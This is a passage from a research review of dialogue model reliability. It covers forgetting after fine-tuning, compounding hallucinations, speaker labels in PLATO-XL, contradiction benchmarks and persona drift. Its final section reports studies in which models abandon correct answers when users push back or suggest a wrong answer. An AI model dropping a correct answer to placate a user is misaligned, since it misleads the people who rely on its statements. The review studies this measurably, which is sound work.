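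One possible explanation is that training a model on answers it does not know teaches it to answer regardless of what it knows. Another is that the new facts use up storage. Kaplan and colleagues' tests with invented place names, described earlier, point instead to interference between similar names. The researchers then varied how closely the names resembled real ones, using four levels, and taught the model 10,000 new facts at each level. Its score fell by 2.1 points with random codes, and by 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the resemblance increased.

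They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which the chance of forgetting a fact rises with

η × √(S/d) / m

where η is the size of each training step, S is the total overlap between the new facts and the old one (the sum of its squares), d is the number of dimensions in the model's vectors, and m is the margin by which the right answer led its nearest rival. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so they should forget less for the same overlap. The experiments do not test that prediction closely, but the researchers saw the same general pattern in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

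The damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues used a method called self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model after it had learned the question format, then penalised later training for moving the model's predictions away from the copy's. This cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. They repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers similar to the data developers use to train assistants. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7.

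These results cover only questions the model could once answer, so they do not show whether fine-tuning on new facts also makes it more likely to guess at other questions. They do show that a fine-tuned chatbot can get a fact wrong even if it learned that fact in pre-training. Blender may have lost some facts this way while learning from crowdworkers' conversations.

### Errors that build on each other

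*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that scale reduces hallucination, claiming that larger language models are less reliable. It argues that gaps in knowledge cannot fully explain hallucination, because models also fabricate details about things they know, and because one fabrication makes the next more likely.

Chakrabarti had models of several sizes write long factual answers, checked each claim, and estimated the error rate at the start of a response and how much it grew by the end. The table gives the starting and final error rates for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with the final rates calculated from the published growth. LongFact++ is a set of prompts for long factual answers. WildHallucinations contains prompts about people, places and things mentioned in real chatbot conversations.

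| Parameters | LongFact++, start | LongFact++, end | WildHallucinations, start | WildHallucinations, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 72% | 89% | 92% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 57% | 66% | 88% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 59% | 82% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 50% | 87% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 34% | 54% | 70% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 45% | 85% |

On LongFact++, each larger model made fewer errors than the one before it, both at the start and at the end. The paper's title is therefore misleading if reliability means how often a claim is right. The title is based on relative growth in the error rate, which was 13.9% for the smallest model and 152.8% for the largest. But the smallest model's error rate started at 63%, so it could not have grown by more than about 59% before reaching 100%. The 4-billion-parameter model had the largest absolute increase, at 23 percentage points,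 compared with 17 for the largest model.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. The odds of an error (wrong claims divided by right ones) have no upper limit, and they rose by a factor of about 1.5 in the smallest model and 3.1 in the largest. For the sizes in between, the factor ranged from 2.1 to 2.7, with no clear trend by size.

WildHallucinations gives the claim better support. The largest model started 44 points ahead of the smallest but finished only 7 ahead, and it ended with more errors than the 14-billion-parameter version. The estimates are imprecise, with a margin of 15 to 18 percentage points on the relative growth for those two models, but most of the benefit of size had gone by the end of a response. Averaged over whole responses, the largest model still had over twice the smallest's share of supported claims (37% against 17%).

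Part of the growth in error rate could come from the order in which models present facts. A biography usually starts with the best-known facts about a person, such as their profession, and moves on to obscure ones. A larger model will know nearly all of the well-known facts but not the obscure ones, so its error rate starts lower and can rise further, even if no error causes another.

Chakrabarti's data on neighbouring claims only partly address why larger models still state falsehoods. In the smallest Qwen3 model, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model. After an unsupported claim, the rates were about 80% and 50%, or 1.08 and 1.71 times as high. The larger model therefore erred less often in both situations, but its error rate depended more on whether the previous claim was supported. The pattern also held among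 responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so topics that are difficult throughout are less likely to explain it, though obscure facts clustered within a response still could.

The paper's strongest evidence for a causal chain comes from an intervention in which a stronger model, the "oracle", computed its own probabilities for each next token. Where these differed enough from the original model's, a program lowered the probability of tokens on which the difference was far from its average, while keeping that average unchanged. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% across six models. Applying it only to the words between one false claim and the next also prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. Those words contain no claims, which suggests that the way a response continues after an error affects whether another follows. But the method relies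 on a model with more knowledge at every step, and some of that knowledge may have leaked into the result.

Errors that follow other errors are also harder to detect. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary, was about a third lower for false claims that came directly after another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. For example, once a model has falsely stated that someone studied in Vienna, its samples tend to agree on a Viennese professor. Replies of a sentence or two, like PLATO-XL's, leave little room for chains of errors, but earlier replies stay in the context, so a chain can continue across turns.

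## Does marking speakers in pre-training reduce contradictions?

Besides their claim about hallucination, Bao and colleagues claim that PLATO-XL's multi-party aware pre-training, which labels every speaker, reduces self-contradiction. The idea is plausible, and experiments suggest that speaker labels help models slightly with related tasks. To settle the matter, someone would need to train the same dialogue model with and without true speaker labels and count its contradictions, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

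### How a thread mixes up its speakers

As with DialoGPT, each path through a comment tree is one training sample, and the model learns to generate the last comment from the earlier ones as context.

Suppose Ana posts that she is a vegetarian and asks what to cook for a friend. Ben suggests steak and adds that he eats it every day. Cara points out that Ana doesn't eat meat. Ana then writes that she hasn't touched a steak in ten years. This path of four comments gives three samples, because each comment after the first serves once as the reply to learn. If someone else had also answered Ana's post directly, that comment would belong to a different path, and the model would never read it together with Ben's.

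Without speaker labels, the model receives the comments as one continuous text. One commenter may write "I'm a vegetarian" and another "I eat steak every day", with no label to show that each "I" is a different person. Bao and colleagues blame this confusion for inconsistent replies.

Reading comprehension has the same problem. Li and Zhao (2021), in *Self- and Pseudo-self-supervised Prediction of Speaker and Key-utterance*, discuss a question about a scene from the TV series *Friends* in which Rachel tells Chandler about a dream. To answer it, a model has to work out that "I" means Rachel and "you" means Chandler, which depends on who is speaking to whom.

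### Role embeddings

PLATO-XL's input for each token is a sum of four vectors, each with 3,072 numbers, and the role embedding is one of them:

input = token + position + type + role

The token vector represents a word or piece of a word, and the position vector represents its place in the text. The type vector separates the context from the reply. The word "I" has the same token vector in Ana's and Ben's comments but a different role vector, so the two inputs differ.

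The user who wrote the reply gets role A in all their comments. The other users get B, C and so on, in what Bao and colleagues call a relative order. The table shows the roles when Ana's last comment is the reply the model is learning to write, assuming that roles are assigned in the order users first appear. It also shows the original PLATO model's scheme, which is based on two speakers taking turns.

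| Comment | Author | PLATO: two alternating roles | PLATO-XL: roles by author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | B | A |
| 2 | Ben | A | B |
| 3 | Cara | B | C |
| 4 (reply to learn) | Ana | A | A |

The alternating roles would be correct if two people had taken turns, but here they attribute Ben's comment to the author of the reply. The model therefore trains on one speaker who claims both to eat steak every day and not to have touched one in ten years. This contradiction comes from the labels and isn't in the original comments. The labels also attribute Ana's first comment to someone else, although her reply should agree with it.

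A always means the person about to speak, so when Ben's comment is the reply to learn, Ben becomes A and Ana becomes B. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes an earlier system that learned a separate speaker vector for each individual and could then reply in that person's style. Role embeddings only show which comments have the same author and cannot store anything about an individual.

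In a chat with one user, PLATO-XL's scheme would give role A to the model's turns and role B to the user's. PLATO's alternating scheme produces the same labels, so any advantage of PLATO-XL's scheme must come from more accurate labels during pre-training. Each role adds only 3,072 parameters to the 11-billion-parameter model.

### Which contradictions could labels prevent?

For CDConv, Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations from two Chinese chatbots, EVA and a version of PLATO. The conversations had about 30 turns each and averaged roughly one contradiction. Of the contradictions, 54% conflicted with the conversation history, 18% were role confusion, and 16% were conflicts within a single reply. Most of the rest were about facts or the time of the chat.

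If speaker labels eliminated role confusion and changed nothing else, contradictions would fall by less than a fifth. In the English self-chats, PLATO-XL gave about a third as many inconsistent replies as PLATO-2. Less role confusion could therefore explain only part of that gap, unless the English PLATO-2 was far more prone to role confusion than the chatbots Zheng and colleagues studied.

Labels could also prevent some conflicts with the history, because a model that loses track of which statements were its own cannot reliably stay consistent with them. Other conflicts have nothing to do with who is speaking. In one CDConv example, a chatbot says it works two or three hours a day, then gives its working hours as 8:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. The chatbot would need to do arithmetic to avoid this contradiction. Labels also cannot help when the earlier statement has dropped out of the context window.

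### Provoking contradictions

Natural contradictions are too rare to collect efficiently, so Zheng and colleagues provoked them. They took a human-written question, recorded the chatbot's answer, and used one of eight methods to produce a follow-up from the user. Annotators removed unsuitable conversations and labelled the chatbot's second reply. The resulting dataset has 11,660 two-turn conversations. The table shows the share of second replies with each fault for some of the methods.

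| Follow-up | Role confusion, EVA | Role confusion, PLATO | History conflict, EVA | History conflict, PLATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short, empty remark | 14% | 27% | 4% | 3% |
| A question about the chatbot's own answer | 2% | 10% | 31% | 17% |
| "Do you know…?", about something the user just said | 0% | 3% | 62% | 43% |
| The first question in other words | 1% | 7% | 24% | 21% |
| Average of all eight methods | 3% | 9% | 30% | 19% |

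Short user remarks caused by far the most role confusion. If the chatbot asks a question and the user only mumbles, the question is still unanswered, and a model that merely continues the text may well answer it itself. On the "Do you know" questions, the chatbot mostly failed to use what the user had said. In one case, a user mentions that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the chatbot then says it doesn't know when they bloom.

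On average, PLATO confused roles three times as often as EVA but conflicted with the history less often. Part of the difference comes from the labelling, because annotators gave each reply only one label and checked for role confusion first. A reply with both faults therefore counted only as role confusion. The two rates add up to 28% for PLATO and 33% for EVA, a smaller gap than the one between their history-conflict rates.

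The implications for speaker labels depend on which version of PLATO was tested. Zheng and colleagues describe a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 32 layers, so it was not PLATO-XL, which has 72 layers. They cite the papers on both PLATO-2 and PLATO-XL but do not specify how the model marked speakers. If it was trained with multi-party roles, its high rate of role confusion would be evidence against that method, especially as EVA2.0, one of the two EVA models they cite, had no speaker labels. If it was trained with alternating roles, the result would fit Bao and colleagues' view that those labels mislead a model. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the chatbots differ because of their architecture and training data.

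Automatic detectors are of limited use for studying role confusion. The best detector that Zheng and colleagues trained scored 49.5 out of 100 for recognising it, compared with 71.0 for history conflicts. A comparison of labelling methods would still need human annotators.

### What happens when the labels are guesses

Gu and colleagues tested speaker labels in pre-training while designing EVA2.0. Their social media data did not record who wrote each comment, so they assumed that every conversation had two people taking turns. They added role embeddings and speaker tokens to a version with 300 million parameters.

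The labels made the model worse. F1, the word-overlap score, fell from 16.2 to 13.3 on single-turn conversations and from 16.6 to 14.4 on longer ones. The replies also became less varied. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the missing speaker identities. Many of the conversations presumably involved more than two people, so the guessed labels would often have been wrong, as PLATO's are for Ana's thread.

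That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fully fit the results. The single-turn tests consist of one message and one reply, so assuming two speakers is nearly always correct, yet F1 fell more there than in longer conversations. The damage must have happened during training. A network can often learn to ignore an uninformative input, so a drop of almost a fifth is surprisingly large. Gu and colleagues suggest that the noise made the model harder to train. A version with true labels would have shown whether the noise or the labelling method itself was at fault, but they could not build one from their data.

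The experiment does not refute the PLATO-XL claim. PLATO-XL's labels came from real user accounts, and word overlap is a poor guide to contradiction.

Gu and colleagues trained their final models without speaker labels. In self-chats, raters gave the largest EVA2.0 model 1.89 for consistency, apparently out of 2, and the original EVA 1.82. CDial-GPT, whose labelling method they had borrowed for the experiment, scored 1.77, but it is about 30 times smaller than EVA2.0. A model can evidently be fairly consistent in short chats without speaker labels. EVA2.0 still sometimes contradicted itself, for example by saying it liked the North and then denying it.

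### Removing true labels

In *A Speaker-aware Parallel Hierarchical Attentive Encoder-Decoder Model for Multi-turn Dialogue Generation*, Wang, Jiang and Wang (2021) ran one of the few ablations of correct speaker labels in models that write replies. They trained three small models (43 to 57 million parameters) on everyday two-person conversations, first with tokens marking the speakers and then without them. They measured perplexity (lower is better) and BLEU-4 (higher is better).

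| Model | Perplexity, with labels | Perplexity, without | BLEU-4, with labels | BLEU-4, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAED (their own design) | 25.67 | 25.77 | 3.52% | 3.05% |
| Standard transformer | 27.34 | 27.93 | 2.09% | 1.97% |
| DialoGPT design | 29.93 | 30.86 | 3.56% | 3.46% |

Every model did slightly worse without speaker labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that speaker tokens make incoherent replies less likely, but they infer this from perplexity and word overlap. Their human raters compared whole models and did not judge the versions without labels, and nobody counted contradictions.

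The effect may be small because speaker labels add little when two people take turns, since a model can infer who is speaking from the turn order. PHAED hardly needs labels because it processes the other speaker's utterances in one part of the network and its own in another. True labels could help more in threads with several users, where the order of comments does not reveal who wrote them, but these models were not trained on such threads.

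*Speaker-Aware BERT for Multi-Turn Response Selection in Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (2020) reports a similarly small effect for a model that selects replies instead of writing them. In technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the model picked the right reply out of ten 83.0% of the time with speaker embeddings and 82.5% without them. This test did not measure consistency either, because the nine wrong replies need not contradict anything.

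### Training a model to work out who is speaking

Some researchers have gone further than supplying labels. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *MPC-BERT*, gave each speaker in a group chat a vector according to the order in which they first appeared. They then trained the model on five extra tasks. In one of them, the program hides the speaker of an utterance and the model has to find an earlier utterance by the same person. For utterance i, the model gives each earlier utterance j a probability

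mᵢⱼ = softmax(uᵢᵀ A uⱼ)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are vectors that represent the utterances, A is a learned matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

On one set of Ubuntu group chats, the full MPC-BERT model identified the speaker of the last utterance 83.5% of the time. Leaving out the pre-training task of finding utterances by the same speaker reduced this to 78.0%. But this change hardly affected the model's accuracy at picking the right reply from ten candidates, which fell from 79.0% to 78.8%. MPC-BERT does not write replies, and its tests did not measure consistency.

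Speaker identification also became harder as conversations grew longer. On another set of Ubuntu chats, accuracy fell from 67.6% with five utterances to 58.5% with fifteen. If PLATO-XL has the same difficulty without speaker labels, the labels should help most in long conversations.

Li and Zhao (2023), in *EM Pre-training for Multi-party Dialogue Response Generation*, studied a different label, the addressee, meaning the earlier utterance that a reply answers. Most group chats do not record this. Their method starts with rough guesses from an existing program and trains a model on them to write replies. The model then helps to improve the guesses. For each earlier utterance i, it calculates how probable the real reply would be if i were the addressee:

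p(i | context, reply) = p(reply | context, i) / Σⱼ p(reply | context, j)

The program keeps the most probable addressee, trains the model again on the most confident guesses, and repeats the process. The method is named after expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating missing labels and improving a model.

The quality of the guesses mattered. After further training on chats with known addressees, a model pre-trained on the refined guesses scored 2.45 on BLEU-4, compared with 2.15 for one pre-trained only on the rough guesses and 2.11 for one that skipped this pre-training. Noisy labels brought almost no benefit, which gives some support to Gu and colleagues' explanation for EVA2.0, although the labels did no harm here.

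Every version of Li and Zhao's model received the speakers' names, so these results do not show what speaker labels contribute. Their human judges rated relevance, fluency and informativeness, but not consistency.

In another of their ablations, the model's BLEU-4 score fell from 2.11 to 1.35 when it read only the chain of utterances leading to a reply instead of the whole chat. PLATO-XL's training samples are chains of this kind, so they may leave out useful context. The loss could be smaller for social media threads, because someone commenting on Reddit may read only one branch, whereas people in an Ubuntu chat room all read the same stream of messages.

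### Knowing the speaker and acting on it

A model may have all the information it needs about the speakers and still confuse them. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter Blender on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game and gave it its own character's name and description, as well as its partner's name. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version of the model and marked every reply in which it mistook its identity. One model playing a kitchen helper told a hunter that it was "just a poor hunter trying to make a living".

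| Model | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Blender, reading 128 tokens | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Blender, reading 1,024 tokens | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Also trained to identify speakers | 10.00% | 49.0% |
| Rereads the character information while writing | 4.00% | 23.8% |
| Rereads it and filters candidate replies | 2.23% | 14.7% |
| People | 1.34% | 5% |

The longer context held all the character information and the whole conversation, but it did not reduce the errors. Training the model to identify speakers did not help either, even though a version with this training could pick the right speaker from 427 characters 87% of the time. Conversations in the game average 13 utterances, which suggests about 650 rated replies per model. With that many, the rise in the error rate from 7.35% to 10.00% could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

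Two other changes did reduce mistaken identity, together cutting it by about two-thirds, far more than chance would explain. In one, the network processed the names, the model's character description and the setting separately each time it produced a token, so the rest of the conversation could not reduce their influence. In the other, a separate classifier estimated which character would say each candidate reply, and the program chose the reply that best fitted the model's own character.

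These results weaken the argument that PLATO-XL must be more consistent because it can distinguish speakers. Role embeddings may affect what the model writes more strongly than a name at the start of the context does, because they are present on every token and throughout pre-training. But this needs testing, since good speaker recognition did not lead to fewer identity mistakes in Shuster and colleagues' models.

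### How large would a direct test need to be?

For a direct test with two small models, one with true role labels and one without, the difficulty is collecting enough contradictions to compare them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

replies from each model. One contradiction in 30 replies is a rate of 3.3%. If labels halved it, a test would need about 1,400 replies per model, compared with the 250 in PLATO-XL's self-chats. For role confusion alone, which occurs in roughly 0.6% of replies, it would need about 7,800.

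The test would need far fewer replies if it provoked the errors. PLATO confused roles 27% of the time when given short remarks, and about 135 replies per model would be enough to detect a fall to half that rate. A research group with modest resources could run this test. The calculation assumes that replies are independent, and a fall in provoked errors may not carry over fully to ordinary chat.

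### Speaker labels in current assistants

Current assistants also receive speaker labels, but as special markers that the chat software adds to each turn. One marker before the turn shows whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the developer's instructions, and another marks its end. During fine-tuning, developers commonly train the model to predict only the assistant's turns. When the assistant is in use, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model writes its reply until it produces the closing marker. Generation then stops, which normally keeps the model from going on to write the user's next message.

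These labels are more reliable than the guessed ones in the EVA2.0 experiment, because the software records who typed each message. Unlike PLATO-XL's roles, which are marked on every token, the marker appears once per turn, so the model has to carry the information about who is speaking across the turn through its attention layers. Developers usually introduce the markers after most of the pre-training is over, so the use of these markers in today's assistants is not evidence for labelling speakers in pre-training.

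This format generally has one role for users, so in group conversations the software has to write people's names into the text so the assistant can tell them apart. *AFA* (2026), a design for shared assistants, handles this outside the language model by recognising the speaker's voice and retrieving that person's stored memory and profile before the model replies. This could stop an assistant from giving one family member an answer meant for another, but it would not by itself stop the assistant from contradicting its own earlier statements.

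Recent tests of group conversation do not yet fill the gap. *MPCEVAL* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind the current generation. The models either wrote the next message in a group chat or generated a whole conversation. One of the benchmark's scores measures "speaker-content consistency". For a whole conversation, a program calculates this score by turning each utterance into a vector and measuring how close it is to the average of a cluster of the same speaker's utterances.

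On a set of group problem-solving discussions, conversations written by the models scored between 0.86 and 0.95, while real ones scored about 0.53. The real conversations probably scored lower because people covered a wider range of subjects; they are unlikely to have contradicted themselves that much more than the models. The score is higher when speakers stay on similar topics, but two statements can be very similar and still conflict. For example, a participant who claims to be in Beijing and later in Shanghai could score well.

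## Do larger models contradict themselves less?

Bao and colleagues credited PLATO-XL's size and speaker labels with reducing both contradictions and false statements. Size could plausibly help, because a larger model predicts human text better and people seldom contradict themselves within a conversation. But researchers have rarely counted contradictions in several sizes of the same model. Much of the newer work on "consistency" measures other things, and the effect of size varies among them.

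### Asking chatbots about what they said

Like Zheng and colleagues, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Inquiries about History*, provoked contradictions instead of waiting for them. They did it by questioning chatbots about their own statements:

1. Two chatbots talk to each other for up to 15 turns.
2. After each message from the chatbot under test, a program picks out names, places, dates and similar details. From "I would love to visit New York next year", it takes "New York" and "next year".
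3. A language model writes a question about one of these details, such as "Where would you like to visit next year?"
4. The chatbot answers, and judges compare the answer with the original message. The conversation then continues as if nobody had asked.

Three annotators judged 50 conversations for each pairing of four chatbots. All four used the same fine-tuning data and rule for picking tokens, which removes two differences that complicate the PLATO-XL results. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

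| Chatbot | Parameters | Questions per conversation | Contradictory answers | Contradictions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 2.7 billion | 6.4 | 44.1% | 2.8 |
| PLATO-2 | 1.6 billion | 5.4 | 24.3% | 1.3 |
| DialoGPT | 762 million | 2.1 | 37.8% | 0.8 |
| DialoFlow | about 770 million | 4.4 | 41.0% | 1.8 |

Blender, the largest model, contradicted itself most often. PLATO-2 contradicted itself far less often than the other three models, whose rates were fairly close. The self-chats in the PLATO-XL paper contained too few contradictions to show a difference between PLATO-2 and Blender, but the difference is clear on the history questions.

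Li and colleagues tested each chatbot at only one size, and the four differ in design and pre-training, so these results don't show that size makes contradictions worse. But a larger number of parameters can't explain why PLATO-2 was more consistent than Blender.

The ranking also depends on the denominator, as it does for factual errors. DialoGPT contradicted itself in a larger share of its answers than PLATO-2 did, but less often per conversation, because it gave fewer details about itself that it could be asked about.

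Three members of the researchers' lab also chatted with the four bots and tried to trap them, and the scores from those chats put the bots in the same order. DialoFlow, the researchers' own model, came third, so they don't seem to have favoured it. The absolute rates apply only to conversations with inserted questions, which contained 1.7 contradictions on average, compared with 0.5 in natural chats between people and the bots.

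### Training against contradictions

Contradictions can also be reduced without adding parameters. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) began with a small model trained on Reddit. They gave it a statement and two possible follow-ups, one contradictory and one neutral. After ordinary training, the model assigned a higher probability to the neutral follow-up only 18% of the time.

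This is likely because a contradiction shares many words with the statement it contradicts. After a speaker says they do not like running, "I love running" fits the topic and vocabulary better than a remark about something else.

Unlikelihood training adds a second term to the training objective. The first term raises the probability of consistent replies as usual, and the second lowers the probability of contradictory ones:

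loss = −Σ log p(token in a consistent reply) − α Σ log(1 − p(token in a contradictory reply))

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the probability the model assigns to a contradictory token, from almost nothing for an unlikely token to a large amount for a very likely one. The examples came from Dialogue NLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier.

After this training, the model preferred the neutral follow-up 78% of the time. In a harder version with full conversations, the figure rose from 36.8% to 69.8%. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to between 11.8 and 11.9, so the model predicted human replies about as well as before.

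The test measures which of two supplied replies a model assigns a higher probability to, not how often the model contradicts itself in its own replies. Its examples also came from the same dataset as the training examples. As with the detector that Nie and colleagues used to choose Blender's replies, the benefit in live chat could be much smaller than the test scores suggest.

### Four meanings of consistency

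Research on newer assistants uses "consistency" for at least four different things.

| What should stay the same | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The model's own statements | It says it has never flown, then describes a flight to Rome |
| Its persona, including tone and stated preferences | A reserved assistant becomes chatty and opinionated |
| Its answer when asked again | It names Canberra as Australia's capital in one chat and Sydney in another |
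| A correct answer when the user objects | It gives up Canberra because the user asks, "Are you sure?" |

Only the first is self-contradiction in the PLATO-XL paper's sense, although the others can lead to it. The last can conflict with the first, for example when an assistant corrects a mistake.

A model can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can stand in for people in surveys. One model, Scout, repeated its answers about 93% of the time but gave contradictory responses to opposing personality statements about 21% of the time. For instance, it might reliably agree both that it is outgoing and that it is reserved. Being more consistent also doesn't always make a model more like people. On questions about values, people gave matching answers to reworded versions about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine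 models did so every time.

### Do larger models keep a persona better?

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, concluded that larger models drift more. They had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal topics, such as regrets and greatest accomplishments. After 12, 24 and 36 topics, the models filled in psychological questionnaires with 40 scales in total. The researchers counted a scale as stable if its scores did not change significantly. The table adds up their counts of stable scales for the models with published sizes. For Mixtral, it gives only the parameters used for each token.

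| Model | Parameters | Stable scales, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13 billion | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 39 billion | 19 |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 20 |
| Qwen2 | 72 billion | 16 |

The smallest version was the most stable in every family, but the largest Llama drifted no more than the middle one. Most of the difference came from 17 scales about relationships and interests. The smallest Llama was stable on 15 of them, and the middle one on none. On the 12 personality scales, the two Mixtral models were stable on the same number, and so were the two Qwen models.

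Some of these changes would be normal in a person. Six of the 17 scales measure how the model regards its conversation partner as a friend, and discussing 36 intimate topics could reasonably change the answers. The definition of stability also favors erratic models, because a real change is harder to detect when scores vary widely.

Choi and colleagues did not measure how often models contradict themselves. They separate identity, meaning style and patterns of response, from the memory needed to avoid conflicting statements. Small models often answered that they were only an AI, which left them with little identity to change. Larger models invented regrets and embarrassing memories, which give a model more opportunities to contradict itself.

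A larger comparison found no simple link between the type of model and drift. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a recorded coding session with 1,242 user turns. At 12 points, they copied the conversation and asked the model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared its answers with those it gave after meaningless filler of the same length. One model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the coding session. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to an assistant's usual manner.

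The score shifted by at least 0.3 points for 17 of the 23 models. Neither a model's family nor whether it was built for reasoning predicted the size of the shift. The score for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 0.83 points, while the score for the larger Opus 4.1 hardly changed. But when the researchers added newer models in September 2026, Opus 5's score shifted the most, by 1.20 points, and GPT-6's hardly changed.

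The absolute numbers are uncertain. Across 57 sessions, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165 points in one model, but five judges' average scores differed even in the direction of the shift. All 23 models read a session written by Claude, so most were continuing another model's text. A model that has no favourite programming language in one chat and prefers Python in another has changed its persona without contradicting itself within either chat.

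### Giving the same answer again

Size helps more clearly when a model answers the same question repeatedly in separate conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran each of 600 tasks ten times on 15 models. When the whole task was in a single message, more capable models generally varied less from run to run. The two least capable, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion), varied most. Small models' scores also tended to drop more when the researchers reworded a task as a list. OLMo 2 kept 86.5% of its original score, while Llama 3.3 (70 billion) kept 93.2%.

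The best current models still sometimes fail on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 136 groups of four related prompts that people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

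Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model answers correctly with probability p each time, independently, its chance of getting four answers right is

p⁴ = 0.97⁴ = 89%

A small error rate can therefore account for most of the lower score, even if the models aren't especially sensitive to wording. The result still matters to users, who may ask similar questions many times. The gap between the rate of getting at least one answer right and the rate of getting all of them right ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across 18 models, so some models were far less dependable than the top five. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so the exam is a poor guide to consistency in written conversation.

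### Keeping a correct answer when the user objects

A model that changes its answer under pressure contradicts itself if it asserts both answers. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice maths questions and then repeated one of three challenges for nine turns, without adding any information. The table compares accuracy on the first turn with the lowest accuracy on any later turn.

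| Challenge | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

When the researchers simply repeated the question to Gemini, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The decline therefore came mainly from the challenges rather than the length of the conversation.

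He and colleagues described these changes with two probabilities. If a is the chance that a model abandons a right answer on any turn, and b is the chance that it corrects a wrong one, its accuracy eventually settles at

long-run accuracy = b / (a + b)

For example, a model that abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 5% of its wrong ones on each turn will end up at 33% accuracy, whatever its starting accuracy. This also explains why challenges can help on very hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points, probably because there were many more wrong answers than right ones for random changes to replace.

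GPT-4o, which is presumably larger than GPT-4.1 nano, lost less accuracy under the same challenges. But this pattern does not hold across other models. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put 700 factual questions to nine models that reason before answering. They then challenged each correct answer with eight objections in random order, such as "Most people disagree with this." The last column is calculated from their counts.

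| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 95% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 40% |
| Qwen3 | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 92% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 13% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89% | 5% |

The two models that abandoned their answers most often were among the most accurate at first, so knowing more facts did not make a model more likely to keep its answers. DeepSeek-R1 has over five times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b but abandoned correct answers about eight times as often. Eight of the nine models were steadier than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning, on a score that penalises early changes most heavily, but DeepSeek-R1 was only slightly steadier.

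Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective objections for every model, while claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective. Many models later returned to the right answer, so they contradicted themselves twice.

Results also depend heavily on the test. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave models elementary maths problems and challenged each answer only once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers. This does not necessarily conflict with the 52% above, because eight objections give a model more chances to back down, and a sum is easier to recheck than a remembered fact.

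In the same study, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 kept at least 97% of its correct answers, while a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept only 57% to 69%, depending on how the follow-up was worded. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy on solvable problems from 95% to about 57%. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model also readily changed its answers under two of the three wordings. Both small and larger models can therefore be steady or unsteady.

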